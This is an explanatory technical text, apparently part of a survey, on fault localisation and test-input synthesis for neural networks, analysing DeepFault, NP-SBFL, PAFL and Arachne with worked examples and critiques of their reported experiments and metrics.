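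The average also favours neurons with large gradients. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's answers or, with a threshold of zero, the ranking, but it can change the synthesised input. Rescaling n1 this way changes its gradient to (20, −10) and the average of the two gradients to (10.5, −4.5). After clipping, the change is (0.1, −0.1) and the new input is (0.6, 0.4). B now scores exactly 1.0, which only ties with A. Two networks that behave identically on every input can therefore produce different synthesised inputs from the same ranking. Dividing each gradient by its length before averaging would remove this dependence on scaling.

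### Inactive neurons

When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative, it outputs zero and still does after a small change to the input, so its gradient is zero. At the input (0.2, 0.6), n1's weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it contributes nothing to the average. If n1 were the only suspicious neuron, the change would be zero and the algorithm would return the original image.

This would happen constantly with plain ReLU, because the algorithm starts from passing inputs and the formulas rank neurons higher if they are seldom active on passing inputs. Neuron B in the earlier ranking example was active on three of the 90 passing inputs, so it would give the algorithm no direction to follow on the other 87.

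The networks in the DeepFault experiments use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01, so an inactive neuron still has a small gradient. For n1 at (0.2, 0.6), the gradient is (0.02, −0.01). A step size of 1 moves the input to (0.22, 0.59), where the sum is −0.15 and the neuron is still inactive. A step size of 10 would change the input by (0.2, −0.1), but the limit cuts this to (0.1, −0.1). The input moves to (0.3, 0.5), where the sum is 0.1 and the neuron is active. The step size can therefore determine whether an inactive neuron becomes active.

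It matters even more in deep networks, because a pixel influences a neuron in the fifth layer through many paths, and each inactive neuron on a path multiplies that path's contribution to the gradient by 0.01. A path through two inactive neurons contributes one ten-thousandth of what it would if both were active. When a list mixes active and inactive neurons, the active ones largely determine the average, even if the inactive ones have higher scores.

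### The 2019 experiments

Eniser and colleagues tested the whole procedure on six small networks. Like MNIST_1, the other two MNIST networks have only fully connected layers. MNIST_2 has six layers of 25 neurons each, and MNIST_3 has eight layers of 20 neurons each. The three CIFAR-10 networks are convolutional and have between about 411,000 and 1.25 million trainable parameters.

The researchers synthesised 100 images, ten per class, for each network, formula and value of k. The control followed the same steps but used randomly chosen neurons instead of the suspicious ones. Five separate runs of the control produced 500 images per setting. The researchers chose the random neurons so that their spread over the layers resembled that of the suspicious neurons. This is a sensible precaution, since exciting neurons near the output may affect the network's answer more than exciting those near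 the input.

The table gives the network's accuracy on the altered images. The network classified every starting image correctly, so its accuracy before the changes was 1.00, and lower figures mean more new errors.

| Network | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
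| MNIST_2 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On MNIST_1, exciting the single neuron that Ochiai ranks highest made the network misclassify 84 of 100 images. Exciting one random neuron caused errors on 41% of the images, so only the difference of 43 percentage points can be attributed to the ranking. The experiments didn't include a control that shifts the pixels at random by the same amount, which would show how many errors come from disturbing the image at all. They also didn't include a standard adversarial attack for comparison.

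Small differences between the formulas may be due to chance. With 100 images, an accuracy of 0.20 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so the results on MNIST_1 don't distinguish Ochiai (0.16) from D* (0.20). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because DeepFault ranks neurons by class and the ten images of a class therefore share the same suspicious neurons. If the top neuron for the digit 7 happens to be particularly effective, it improves the results for all ten 7s.

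Eniser and colleagues compared the formulas with the random control using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. They report significant differences at every k for Tarantula and Ochiai on all six networks, and for D* on the MNIST networks. Accuracy can hardly explain the difference in two settings: D* and random neurons give nearly the same accuracy on MNIST_2 with k = 1, and Ochiai is only three points below random on CIFAR_3. But the loss is higher than with random neurons in both settings (3.97 against 2.78, and 1.77 against 1.21), so the network put less probability on the right answers even though it made about as many mistakes.

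No formula was best on every network. Ochiai did best on MNIST_1 and MNIST_3, and Tarantula did best on the CIFAR-10 networks for most values of k. On all three CIFAR-10 networks, exciting the neurons chosen with D* produced no more errors than exciting random ones, and CIFAR_2 classified all 100 altered images correctly.

### How much the images changed

The distances between the original and altered images reveal more about the method than the accuracies do. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes of all the pixels. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These are the averages that Eniser and colleagues report for each way of choosing neurons:

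| | MNIST L1 | MNIST L2 | MNIST L-infinity | CIFAR-10 L1 | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 40.3 | 1.97 | 0.1 | 6,575.6 | 180.23 | 19.41 |
| Ochiai | 41.0 | 1.98 | 0.1 | 4,825.3 | 110.45 | 7.84 |
| D* | 41.5 | 1.99 | 0.1 | 4,823.2 | 109.4 | 7.39 |
| Random | 39.2 | 1.92 | 0.1 | 4,988.1 | 121.73 | 11.63 |

In the original table, the L1 and L2 columns for CIFAR-10 are swapped. This must be a mistake, since the L1 distance can never be smaller than the L2 distance.

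The slip probably explains a wrong percentage in the paper. Eniser and colleagues write that the average CIFAR-10 image changed by less than 0.03% of the largest possible amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each of which can change by at most 255, so the largest possible total change is 783,360. At k = 10, where the changes were largest, the average L1 distance was 7,216.6, or 0.92% of that total. The L2 distance was 179.07, which is 0.023% of the total. The correct percentage is therefore about 40 times the one based on L2, but the change is still small, at about 2.3 steps per value on a scale of 255.

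On MNIST, the average L-infinity distance is 0.1 (to one decimal place) for every formula and every k. The perturbation limit is also 0.1, and no image can exceed it, so nearly every image must have had at least one pixel changed by that amount or very close to it. Eniser and colleagues, however, write that the limit rarely constrained the images.

Judging by the other two distances, nearly all the changed pixels seem to have changed by the full 0.1. If 410 pixels each change by exactly 0.1, the L1 distance is 41.0 and the L2 distance is 0.1 × √410 = 2.02. Ochiai's images have an L1 distance of 41.0 and an L2 distance of 1.98. Smaller changes spread over more pixels would give the same L1 distance but a lower L2 distance. Most of the roughly 370 unchanged pixels are probably black background, where the value is already 0 and a negative gradient can't lower it further.

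The limit therefore affected every MNIST result. The algorithm kept the sign of each pixel's average gradient and largely discarded its size. This makes it very similar to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. DeepFault uses the activations of the suspicious neurons in place of the loss. Eniser and colleagues calculate that the total change is about 5.3% of the largest possible change to an MNIST image, but this is more than half of what the limit allows.

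The claim holds up better on CIFAR-10. The average largest change was between 9 and 16, depending on k, and the limit was 25.5. Because the limit did not equalize the changes, neurons with larger gradients produced larger ones. Tarantula's images changed by about a third more than the random ones in L1 and by about half more in L2, although Eniser and colleagues describe the distances for the formulas as very close to those for random neurons. Tarantula was also the most successful formula on these networks, so part of its advantage may come from larger changes. Size can't explain all the results, since Ochiai's images changed slightly less than the random ones and still produced far more errors on CIFAR_1 and CIFAR_2. An experimenter could separate the effect of size from the effect of neuron choice by scaling every change to the same length before adding it to the image.

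### Whether the activations rose

The method assumes that the altered images excite the targeted neurons. Eniser and colleagues checked this and found that activation increased in 91% to 99% of cases on the MNIST networks and 88% to 92% on the CIFAR-10 networks. The rates were lowest at the largest k, as one would expect, since a change that excites one neuron may not excite another, and such conflicts become more common as more neurons are targeted. A tiny increase counts as much as a large one, so the percentages don't show how strongly the images excited the neurons.

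The CIFAR-10 average combines rates of 91% to 97% for Tarantula and Ochiai with rates of 65% to 81% for D*. The researchers also found that when images excited the top 10 neurons ranked by Tarantula or Ochiai, the activations of the top 50 rose in 89% of cases, compared with 15% for D*.

The D* results don't fit Eniser and colleagues' description of these figures as the percentage of suspicious neurons whose values increased. For images made to excite the top 40 neurons, the rate is 65%, which would mean that 26 of the 40 increased. The top 50 include the same 26, so their rate should be at least 52%, but the reported rate is 17%. The figures may instead be the percentage of images that raised some combined activation of the group. Whatever the exact measure, neurons near the top of a D* list evidently respond to very different changes in an image, while those near the top of the other two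 lists respond to similar changes.

D* may therefore have failed on CIFAR-10 because the algorithm could not excite D*'s neurons together, even if those neurons were related to the errors. Exciting them one at a time on the same images could test this.

### Do the gradients of random neurons cancel out?

The random control gets weaker as k, the number of excited neurons, grows. On MNIST_3, exciting one random neuron reduced accuracy to 0.39, but exciting ten reduced it only to 0.87. On the other two MNIST networks, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and from 0.49 to 0.86 between k = 1 and k = 10. The suspicious neurons were mostly about as effective at k = 10 as at k = 1, so the ranking looks much better at k = 10. Tarantula's lead over random neurons on MNIST_3 is 74 points there, compared with 23 at k = 1.

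Conflicting gradients are one possible cause. The average of ten equally long gradients is as long as each of them if they all point the same way, but only about 1/√10, or 32%, as long if their directions are unrelated. The gradients of suspicious neurons on MNIST do seem to point in similar directions, since images that excite the top neuron usually excite the whole top ten. The gradients of ten random neurons are less likely to align, so averaging would weaken the control more than the method being tested.

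The CIFAR-10 distances support part of this account. Averaged over the three formulas, the L2 distance fell 42%, from 179.07 at k = 10 to 104.72 at k = 50. If the gradients were equally long and unrelated, the average of 50 would be about 55% shorter than the average of ten, while if they were identical, it would be no shorter. The observed drop is between these two cases, closer to the unrelated one. Eniser and colleagues don't report how the distance changed with k for random neurons, a comparison that would settle the matter.

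On MNIST, shrinking gradients can't be the whole explanation. Most of the shrinkage has no effect because each pixel can move by at most 0.1, and it moves that far whether its scaled gradient is 0.6 or 0.2. The random images changed almost as much as the others, with an average L1 distance of 39.2 compared with 40.3 to 41.5. But the direction of the change was a compromise between the neurons' gradients. If the gradients of ten neurons are unrelated, each neuron gains only about a third as much activation as it would if the algorithm excited it alone.

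Even that may not be enough to explain why accuracy went up with k for random neurons. If each neuron's activation is as likely to help the right answer as to harm it, ten random effects add up to about √10 times a single one. Exciting ten neurons a third as strongly should then typically affect the answer about as much as fully exciting one, and accuracy should stay roughly flat as k rises. Perhaps a few neurons in each network have an exceptionally strong influence on the answer. A random draw of one sometimes picks such a neuron and puts the entire change into it, while a draw of ten spreads the change over nine others as well.

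The fairest comparison in these experiments is therefore at k = 1, where there is nothing to average. The ranking still has a clear advantage there. Eight of the nine combinations of formula and MNIST network are well below the random control, and the ninth, D* on MNIST_2, is level with it. CIFAR-10 has no such comparison because the smallest k was 10. A better control for larger k would use groups of unsuspicious neurons whose gradients agree about as well as those of the suspicious neurons. If those groups produced as many errors, the advantage at large k would come from gradient agreement rather than suspiciousness.

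### Running time

Eniser and colleagues needed about one second to synthesise an MNIST image and 24.3 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, on a server with no graphics card listed. The time grew steeply with the number of neurons, k. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Tarantula took 4 seconds per image with 10 neurons and 80 seconds with 50. Tarantula was also slower than Ochiai and D*, and synthesis took longer for neurons in deeper layers.

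Most of this computation is avoidable. The published algorithm computes a separate gradient for each suspicious neuron and then averages them. The average of several gradients equals the gradient of the average activation, so the program can instead average the activations first and compute only one gradient. In the worked example, the average activation is (n1 + n2)/2 = (3x1)/2 as long as both neurons are active, and its gradient is (1.5, 0), as before. The computation time then hardly depends on k.

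Rashedi and Schupp use this shortcut. They also drop every layer after the one that contains the suspicious neurons. This doesn't change the gradient, because a neuron's activation doesn't depend on later layers. On a network with the same layout as MNIST_3, their program made 9,000 images in 1.06 seconds. DeepFault's code took 322.24 seconds for the same number, even after Rashedi and Schupp updated it to use a newer version of TensorFlow, the software library it runs on. With the original version of TensorFlow, DeepFault's code took 7.81 seconds for ten images but 2,020.84 seconds for 100, so making the 100 images in ten batches of ten would have been about 26 times as fast. They suspect that the old version managed memory poorly. FGSM took 1.68 seconds for the 9,000 images. It was much faster than their program for small batches, taking 0.02 seconds for 100 images compared with 1.02.

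### Repeating the step

DeepFault changes each image only once. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and in a ReLU network it stays exact only until some neuron switches on or off. After that, the best direction may be different, so it can help to take several steps and recompute the gradient before each one.

Rashedi and Schupp do this and measure how often a network assigns the altered images to class 0, when none of the originals belonged to that class. On handwritten digits, going from one step to ten raised the rate from 24.54% to 63.12% for a fully connected network but lowered it from 6.38% to 1.58% for a small convolutional one. For two larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rate stayed between 6% and 7%. The extra steps didn't help every network, perhaps because exciting the same neurons further can push an image past class 0 into another class.

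Their version also differs from DeepFault by adding up the gradients instead of averaging them, so a larger k means a larger step. If the gradients agree, the sum of 50 is five times as long as the sum of ten. The improvement they found for one network when they raised k from 10 to 50 may therefore come partly from the larger step, and not only from using more neurons.

Rashedi and Schupp's algorithm also differs in having no perturbation limit. They report that some of their altered digits are hardly recognisable and look more like a 0, so the answer "0" may not be a mistake for those images. To take several steps and keep the images recognisable, an engineer has to apply the limit to the total change from the original image rather than to each step separately. In the worked example, the average gradient is the same at (0.6, 0.5), so a second step would lead to (0.7, 0.5). That point is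 0.1 from the previous one but 0.2 from the original, so the program should move it back to (0.6, 0.5).

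## Tracing chains of neurons instead of single ones

DeepFault ranks all of a network's hidden neurons in one list. If the top ten for the digit 9 include two neurons in the second layer and eight in the fifth, the list doesn't show whether the two influence the eight. A wrong answer develops over several layers, which is a reason to look for chains of neurons instead of single ones. For example, a first-layer neuron may respond to a stray pen stroke, a third-layer neuron may respond to that stroke as part of a loop, and the output neuron for 8 may then have the highest activation.

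Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) make this objection in *NP-SBFL*, which introduces the chain method mentioned earlier. (Hashemifar and colleagues published the journal version, *Path Analysis*, in 2025.) NP-SBFL looks for faulty pathways, which are sequences of neurons running from the first hidden layer to the last. Scoring every pathway is impractical because taking one neuron from each of MNIST_1's five layers already gives 30⁵, or 24.3 million, combinations. NP-SBFL therefore identifies the neurons that mattered for each answer, scores them one layer at a time, and joins the top neurons of each layer into a path.

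### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To decide which neurons mattered, NP-SBFL uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique for explaining a network's answers. LRP starts with the score of the answer and passes it backwards. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

```
R_j  = sum over k of  R_k * z_jk / (z_1k + z_2k + ...)
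z_jk = activation of neuron j * weight from j to k
```

Here `R_j` is the relevance of neuron j, and k runs over the neurons in the next layer. The second line is the usual definition of a contribution.

The network from the earlier worked example has n1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), n2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and a score for class B of 0.5 × n1 + 0.6 × n2. For the synthesised input (0.6, 0.5), that score is 0.35 + 0.66 = 1.01. So n1 gets a relevance of 0.35 and n2 gets 0.66. The activation of n1 is 0.7, made up of 1.2 from x1 minus 0.5 from x2, so x1 receives 1.2/0.7 of n1's relevance and x2 receives −0.5/0.7 of it. The same steps for n2 complete the table:

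| | From n1 | From n2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| x2 | −0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.01 |

The total stays at 1.01 in every layer. Although x2 is almost as high as x1, its relevance is close to zero because its two effects nearly cancel.

Like the continuous score of Gao and colleagues, relevance depends on a neuron's outgoing weights. LRP also starts from the answer the network gave, so on a failing image it finds the neurons that supported the wrong answer. But the basic formula is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. At the input (0.51, 1.0), the sum inside n1 is only 0.02, so x1 would receive 51 times n1's relevance and x2 would receive −50 times that relevance. Programmers usually add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

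### Critical neurons and how they form a path

NP-SBFL then keeps only the critical neurons of each layer, which are the smallest set of neurons with positive relevance whose combined relevance exceeds a fraction α of the relevance that reaches the inputs. Hashemifar and colleagues set α to 0.7. Suppose that for one image the relevance adds up to 1.00 and a layer's neurons have relevances of 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.05. The top neuron falls short of 0.70, but the top two reach 0.80, so those two are critical. A different image may have different critical neurons.

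For each image, the program counts only the neurons that are critical for that image. It then scores the neurons and takes the top k from each layer. Setting k = 1 gives a single path, while k = 10 selects 50 neurons in MNIST_1, which form 100,000 possible paths.

This procedure still scores neurons individually and never checks whether the selected neurons are critical on the same images. For example, out of ten failing images, neuron A in the second layer might be critical on the first five and neuron B in the third layer on the other five. If neither is critical on any passing image, each may score highest in its layer, and NP-SBFL will join them into a path that no failing image used. The weight from A to B could even be zero. Counting how often two neurons are critical together would test the objection directly. Two neighbouring layers of MNIST_1 have only 900 such pairs, so this would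 take little compute, although many pairs would be critical together on very few failing images.

### What the restriction does to the formulas

The algorithm in the 2023 version by Hashemifar and colleagues counts only critical neurons, with separate counts for active and inactive ones. Their networks use plain ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs zero and contributes nothing to the next layer. Its relevance is therefore zero, and it can't be critical. Hashemifar and colleagues don't mention that, as a result, the activation threshold makes no difference and the two inactive counts, `nf` and `np`, stay at zero for every neuron.

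The algorithm passes only a neuron's own four counts to the formula, so the number of failing inputs for that neuron is `af` + `nf` = `af`, and the number of passing inputs is `ap`. The three formulas then simplify:

```
Barinel   = af / (af + ap)
Ochiai    = af / √(af * (af + ap)) = √Barinel
Tarantula = (af/af) / (af/af + ap/ap) = 0.5
```

Ochiai is now the square root of Barinel, so both formulas rank the neurons in the same order. Tarantula gives 0.5 to every neuron that is critical on at least one failing and one passing image, so its ranking would consist mostly of ties, and the selection would depend on how the program breaks them.

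This is inferred from the printed definitions, not the released code, but the published results fit it well. With multi-stage gradient ascent (described below), Ochiai and Barinel gave identical accuracy in 16 of 18 settings and differed by about two percentage points or less in the other two. Tarantula often selected completely different neurons, especially in convolutional networks. If the code had used the same totals of failing and passing inputs for every neuron, Tarantula and Barinel would have agreed, as they do in DeepFault. Hashemifar and colleagues take the difference as a sign that Tarantula finds more reliable neurons. Anyone with the code could settle this by printing the Tarantula scores and counting how many equal 0.5.

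### Multi-stage gradient ascent

After selecting the neurons, NP-SBFL alters correctly classified images to excite them. A change that excites a neuron in a late layer can switch off a selected neuron in an earlier one. Hashemifar and colleagues therefore replace DeepFault's single step with multi-stage gradient ascent (MGA), which works through the layers in order. At layer L, it changes the image to lower this loss:

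```
loss_L = -a_L + sum over earlier layers l of ( -a_l + |a_L - a_l| )
```

Here `a_L` is the activation of the target neuron in the current layer and `a_l` is the activation of a target neuron in an earlier layer. The first term rewards a high `a_L`, and `-a_l` does the same for earlier layers. The last term penalises differences between layers.

With two layers, the loss equals minus twice the smaller activation. If `a_1` is larger than `a_2`, the loss is −a_2 − a_1 + a_1 − a_2 = −2a_2, and if `a_2` is larger, it is −2a_1. For example, if the activations are 1.0 and 0.6, the loss is −1.2. Raising the first activation to 1.1 doesn't change the loss, while raising the second to 0.7 lowers it to −1.4. The stronger activation therefore has no effect on the loss until the weaker one reaches the same level. This means an earlier activation can fall to the level of the current one before the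 drop raises the loss.

From the third layer on, the objective can lower the current neuron's activation. If `a_3` is larger than both `a_1` and `a_2`, the loss is `a_3 − 2a_1 − 2a_2`, so lowering `a_3` reduces the loss. The objective therefore evens out the activations along the path as well as raising them. It also compares activations in different layers, so the rescaling of weights described earlier could change its result. MGA, like DeepFault's single step, can't directly activate an inactive plain ReLU neuron.

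The algorithm first checks whether the network still classifies the image correctly. If it does, the algorithm takes one step for each layer, recomputing the gradient each time, and then checks again. It stops when the network misclassifies the image or after a set number of rounds.

### The rerun of DeepFault

Hashemifar and colleagues used the same six architectures as Eniser and colleagues but trained the networks themselves. They altered every test image that a network classified correctly (9,512 to 9,631 images for each MNIST network and 7,066 to 7,634 for each CIFAR-10 network) instead of 100 per setting.

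The comparison includes DeepFault, whose results were much weaker than the original ones. The table shows the percentage of altered images that the networks still classified correctly. All results use the Ochiai formula.

| Network | k | DeepFault, original | DeepFault, rerun | NP-SBFL with MGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 16 | 53.7 | 46.5 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 20 | 68.4 | 41.0 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 20 | 48.9 | 33.0 |
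| MNIST_2 | 10 | 23 | 68.6 | 34.5 |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 10 | 56.2 | 38.2 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 13 | 78.4 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 16 | 47.8 | 31.6 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 47 | 61.8 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | 88 | 99.2 | 25.5 |

MGA produced more errors than the rerun of DeepFault in every row, but fewer than the original DeepFault in seven of the nine. Its advantage on the MNIST networks therefore depends on using the weaker rerun as the baseline. The rerun also casts doubt on the original effect. On MNIST_1 with k = 1, exciting the top Ochiai neuron left 53.7% of images correctly classified, while exciting random neurons in the original experiment left 59%. The networks were different, so this isn't a proper comparison, but Hashemifar and colleagues didn't run their own random control.

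The gap between 16% and 53.7% is too large to be explained by chance, even with only 100 images in the original experiment. It may be partly because the rerun changed the images less. Ochiai's MNIST images had an average L1 distance of 29.4 from the unmodified images in the rerun, compared with 41.0 before, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The switch from leaky to plain ReLU may also matter, because inactive neurons have no gradient under plain ReLU. This could have made the remaining gradients smaller and less effective, though it can't often have left an MNIST image unchanged, since the largest pixel change per image averaged 25.4 on a scale of 255, close to the limit of 25.5. Training the same architecture twice can also produce quite different neurons, and neither experiment repeated the training to measure this.

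### Whether the comparison is fair

MGA had much more freedom to change the images than DeepFault did. The settings and the measured distances for MNIST were as follows, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1:

| | DeepFault, rerun | NP-SBFL with MGA |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1 | 5 |
| Stated limit | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Steps per image | one | one per layer, repeated |
| Average largest pixel change | 0.10 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
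| Average L1 distance, k = 1 | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| Average L1 distance, k = 10 | 24.1 | 53.5 |

MGA's seemingly stricter limit of 0.006 must apply to each step and not to the total change, because its images ended up about 30 times that far from the originals. At k = 10, MGA changed the images more than twice as much as DeepFault, and it could check the network's answer and keep going until it succeeded. Some of its extra errors must come from these advantages. A fair test would give DeepFault the same number of steps and apply the same limit to the total change.

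Hashemifar and colleagues also tested a version of NP-SBFL with ordinary gradient ascent, which helps separate the effect of which neurons are chosen from the effect of how they are excited. On the CIFAR-10 networks, this version used the same step size and limit as DeepFault. With Tarantula and k = 10, choosing neurons layer by layer hurt on CIFAR_1, where accuracy was 60.0% with the path neurons and 42.3% with DeepFault's, but helped on CIFAR_2, where it was 47.4% with the path neurons and 62.6% with DeepFault's. The same reversal occurred with Ochiai. The comparison isn't exact, because the path version excites k neurons in every layer, not k in total. Switching from ordinary gradient ascent to MGA while keeping the path neurons lowered accuracy on both networks, to 30.8% and 38.0%. MGA's overall success therefore seems to come more from how it changes the images than from which neurons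 are chosen.

The tests on other datasets don't resolve this question. Hashemifar and colleagues trained the CIFAR_2 architecture on four more datasets and applied MGA with Tarantula and k = 50. Accuracy on the altered images was 35.6% for clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 34.6% for facial expressions (FER2013), 20.2% for traffic signs (GTSRB) and 43.0% for photographs of objects (Caltech101). They didn't test DeepFault or randomly chosen neurons on these datasets. The changes to the images were also large. The largest pixel change averaged 108 out of 255 for clothing and 158 for faces, which are more than four and six times the change DeepFault allows.

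### The "fault detection rate"

Hashemifar and colleagues report fault detection rates of 96.75% for MGA with Tarantula and 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai in their abstract. The DeepFault rate is hard to reconcile with a table in which DeepFault leaves 99.2% of the CIFAR_3 images correctly classified. The 2025 version's description of the underlying ratio as failed tests divided by all tests can't be right, because it would give 0.8% for CIFAR_3, where the reported value is 100%.

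The 2023 version has a description that fits. The ratio is the share of failing synthesised images that activate the suspicious path. DeepFault made the CIFAR_3 network misclassify about 58 of 7,634 images, and all of those 58 activated the path, so the rate is 100%. Averaging this ratio over all 18 combinations of network and k gives the two figures in the abstract. These averages can be set beside the actual failure rates:

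| Method | Images misclassified | Images activating the path | Misclassified images activating the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault, Tarantula | 37.6% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| DeepFault, Ochiai | 28.4% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| MGA, Tarantula | 66.6% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| MGA, Ochiai | 72.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% |

The last column contains the "fault detection rates". By that measure, Tarantula is far better than Ochiai for MGA, although Ochiai produced more errors. The last two columns are almost the same in every row, so misclassified images activate the path about as often as altered images in general. If activating the path caused the errors, misclassified images should activate it more often.

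The ratio also rises with k because selecting more neurons makes a path easier to activate. An image apparently counts as activating the path if at least one selected neuron is active in each layer. MNIST_3 has 20 neurons per layer, so k = 10 selects half of them. If each neuron were active on half the images, independently of the others, about 99% of images would activate such a path by chance. At k = 10, the reported share was at least 98.9% for every method and formula on the MNIST networks.

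Hashemifar and colleagues report correlations of 0.90 to 1 between how often images activate the path and how often tests fail. But their measure of how often tests fail is again the share of misclassified images that activate the path, which will naturally be close to the share of all images that do. For DeepFault with Ochiai on the CIFAR-10 networks, correlating these two shares reproduces the reported value of 0.91. Using the actual failure rates for the same nine settings gives a correlation of about −0.46.

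The path figures may also contain a measurement error. For CIFAR_1 with k = 30, MGA had the same accuracy and the same loss with Ochiai and Barinel, which strongly suggests that both formulas chose the same neurons and produced the same images. Yet the reported share of images that activated the path was 84% with Ochiai and only 1% with Barinel. Until someone explains the difference, the accuracies are a safer guide than the fault detection rates.

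If Tarantula's scores are mostly ties, its MGA results serve as an accidental control, because the program's tie-breaking largely chose the neurons. MGA produced errors on 66.6% of images with those neurons and on 72.6% with neurons chosen by Ochiai. Most of the errors would then come from the way MGA changes images, and only a small part from the ranking.

*DeepCNP* uses critical paths for testing without first ranking them by suspiciousness. It aims to exercise all the network's decision paths by selecting a path and repeatedly altering inputs until one follows it. This removes the need to identify which path is faulty, but even after covering every path, a tester still has to find out why the resulting errors occur.

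### Sequences of states in recurrent networks

NP-SBFL doesn't work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence such as a sentence one item at a time. After each word, a recurrent network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward, so each neuron's value can change from word to word. A single active-or-inactive mark per sentence wouldn't show when each neuron was active. *PAFL* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) instead tracks how the network's state changes over time.

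The method converts the recurrent network into a probabilistic finite automaton, a simpler model with a finite number of states and a probability for each move between them. A common way to build one is to group similar hidden states and treat each group as a single state. Each sentence then becomes a sequence of states, and the method scores short runs of n consecutive states, called n-grams, by how strongly they correlate with failures.

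To see why the order matters, suppose two failing sentences pass through the states C-B-A and B-A-C, and two passing sentences pass through C-A-B and A-B-C. Every sentence visits A, B and C once, so scoring single states can't separate failures from passes. But the pair B-A occurs in both failing sentences and in neither passing one, so its Ochiai score is 1, the maximum. Unlike NP-SBFL, this method counts the elements of a sequence together, so it can detect a sequence whose elements don't look suspicious individually.

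To score a whole sentence, Ishimoto and colleagues average the scores of its n-grams. In C-B-A, the pair C-B occurs in one of the two failing sentences and has an Ochiai score of 0.71, so the average is about 0.85. Both passing sentences score 0. They tested whether such scores pick out inputs that the network tends to get wrong, using eight datasets and three kinds of recurrent network, and found that the scores identified faulty parts when n was greater than one. Their method was better than an existing fault localisation method in 66.74% of the settings.

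That result is only a moderate success, since the method had no clear advantage in the remaining third. An earlier technical report in Japanese, *確率的オートマトンとn-gramに基づくRNNに対するバグ限局* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2022), compared against random selection. On two difficult datasets, RTMR and IMDB, inputs with suspicious sequences were harder for the networks than randomly chosen inputs in 83% of the settings. Both results suggest that suspicious sequences help predict errors, but not that they cause them, since a long or ambiguous sentence could produce both. The sequences also belong to the automaton, which only approximates the network, so an engineer repairing the network would still have to work out which weights produce them.

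## Localising by gradients, interventions and Shapley values

Counting activations shows when a neuron was active, but not whether its activity affected the answer. Other methods measure that effect more directly. Gradient methods compute how the loss would respond to a change in a weight, interventions set a neuron to a different value and run the network again, and Shapley values average a neuron's effect over many partly switched-off copies of the network. Most of these methods take more computation than counting, and each can go wrong in its own ways.

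### Arachne's two criteria

Arachne, a repair method by Sohn and colleagues, ranks individual weights. The 2019 version considers only the weights between the last hidden layer and the outputs, because a change in an earlier layer would affect more of the network's behaviour. In their CIFAR-10 network, 4,096 neurons feed ten outputs, so there are 40,960 candidate weights.

Arachne computes two numbers for each weight, using only failing inputs:

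```
gradient loss  = how fast the loss changes with the weight
forward impact = activation of the feeding neuron * weight
```

A high gradient loss means a small change to the weight would change the loss a lot. A high forward impact means the weight currently contributes a lot to an output. Sohn and colleagues treat these as separate criteria because the most influential weight is not necessarily the cause of the error. Arachne selects the Pareto front, which contains every weight for which no other weight scores higher on both criteria.

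Suppose a network mistakes a 4 for a 9. It gives the 9 a probability of 0.6, the 4 a probability of 0.3, and all the other digits together 0.1. With the usual cross-entropy loss and softmax outputs (which turn scores into probabilities), the gradient for a last-layer weight is the feeding neuron's activation times an error term. For a wrong digit the error term is its probability, so 0.6 for the 9. For the right digit it is the probability minus 1, so −0.7 for the 4. Four of the weights might look like this:

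| Weight | Feeding activation | Output it feeds | Value | Size of gradient loss | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 2.0 | 9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| w2 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| w3 | 1.0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| w4 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

w1 beats w4 on both criteria, so w4 drops out. Nothing beats w2 on gradient loss or w3 on forward impact, and w1 is ahead of each of them on the other criterion. The Pareto front is therefore w1, w2 and w3.

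This table ignores the signs of the gradients, but the published algorithm doesn't specify whether to. If a programmer keeps the signs, w2 and w4 have gradients of −1.4 and −0.7 and fall to the bottom of the list. The front then contains only w1 and w3, which both feed the wrong answer, so the repair never strengthens the right one.

Arachne also filters the weights before it computes the front. For each failing input, it keeps the 20 weights with the highest gradient loss, which makes 100 weights for five inputs. The filter can therefore drop a weight with a modest gradient before Arachne considers its forward impact, even if that impact is very large. If the filter kept only two of the four weights above, it would drop w3.

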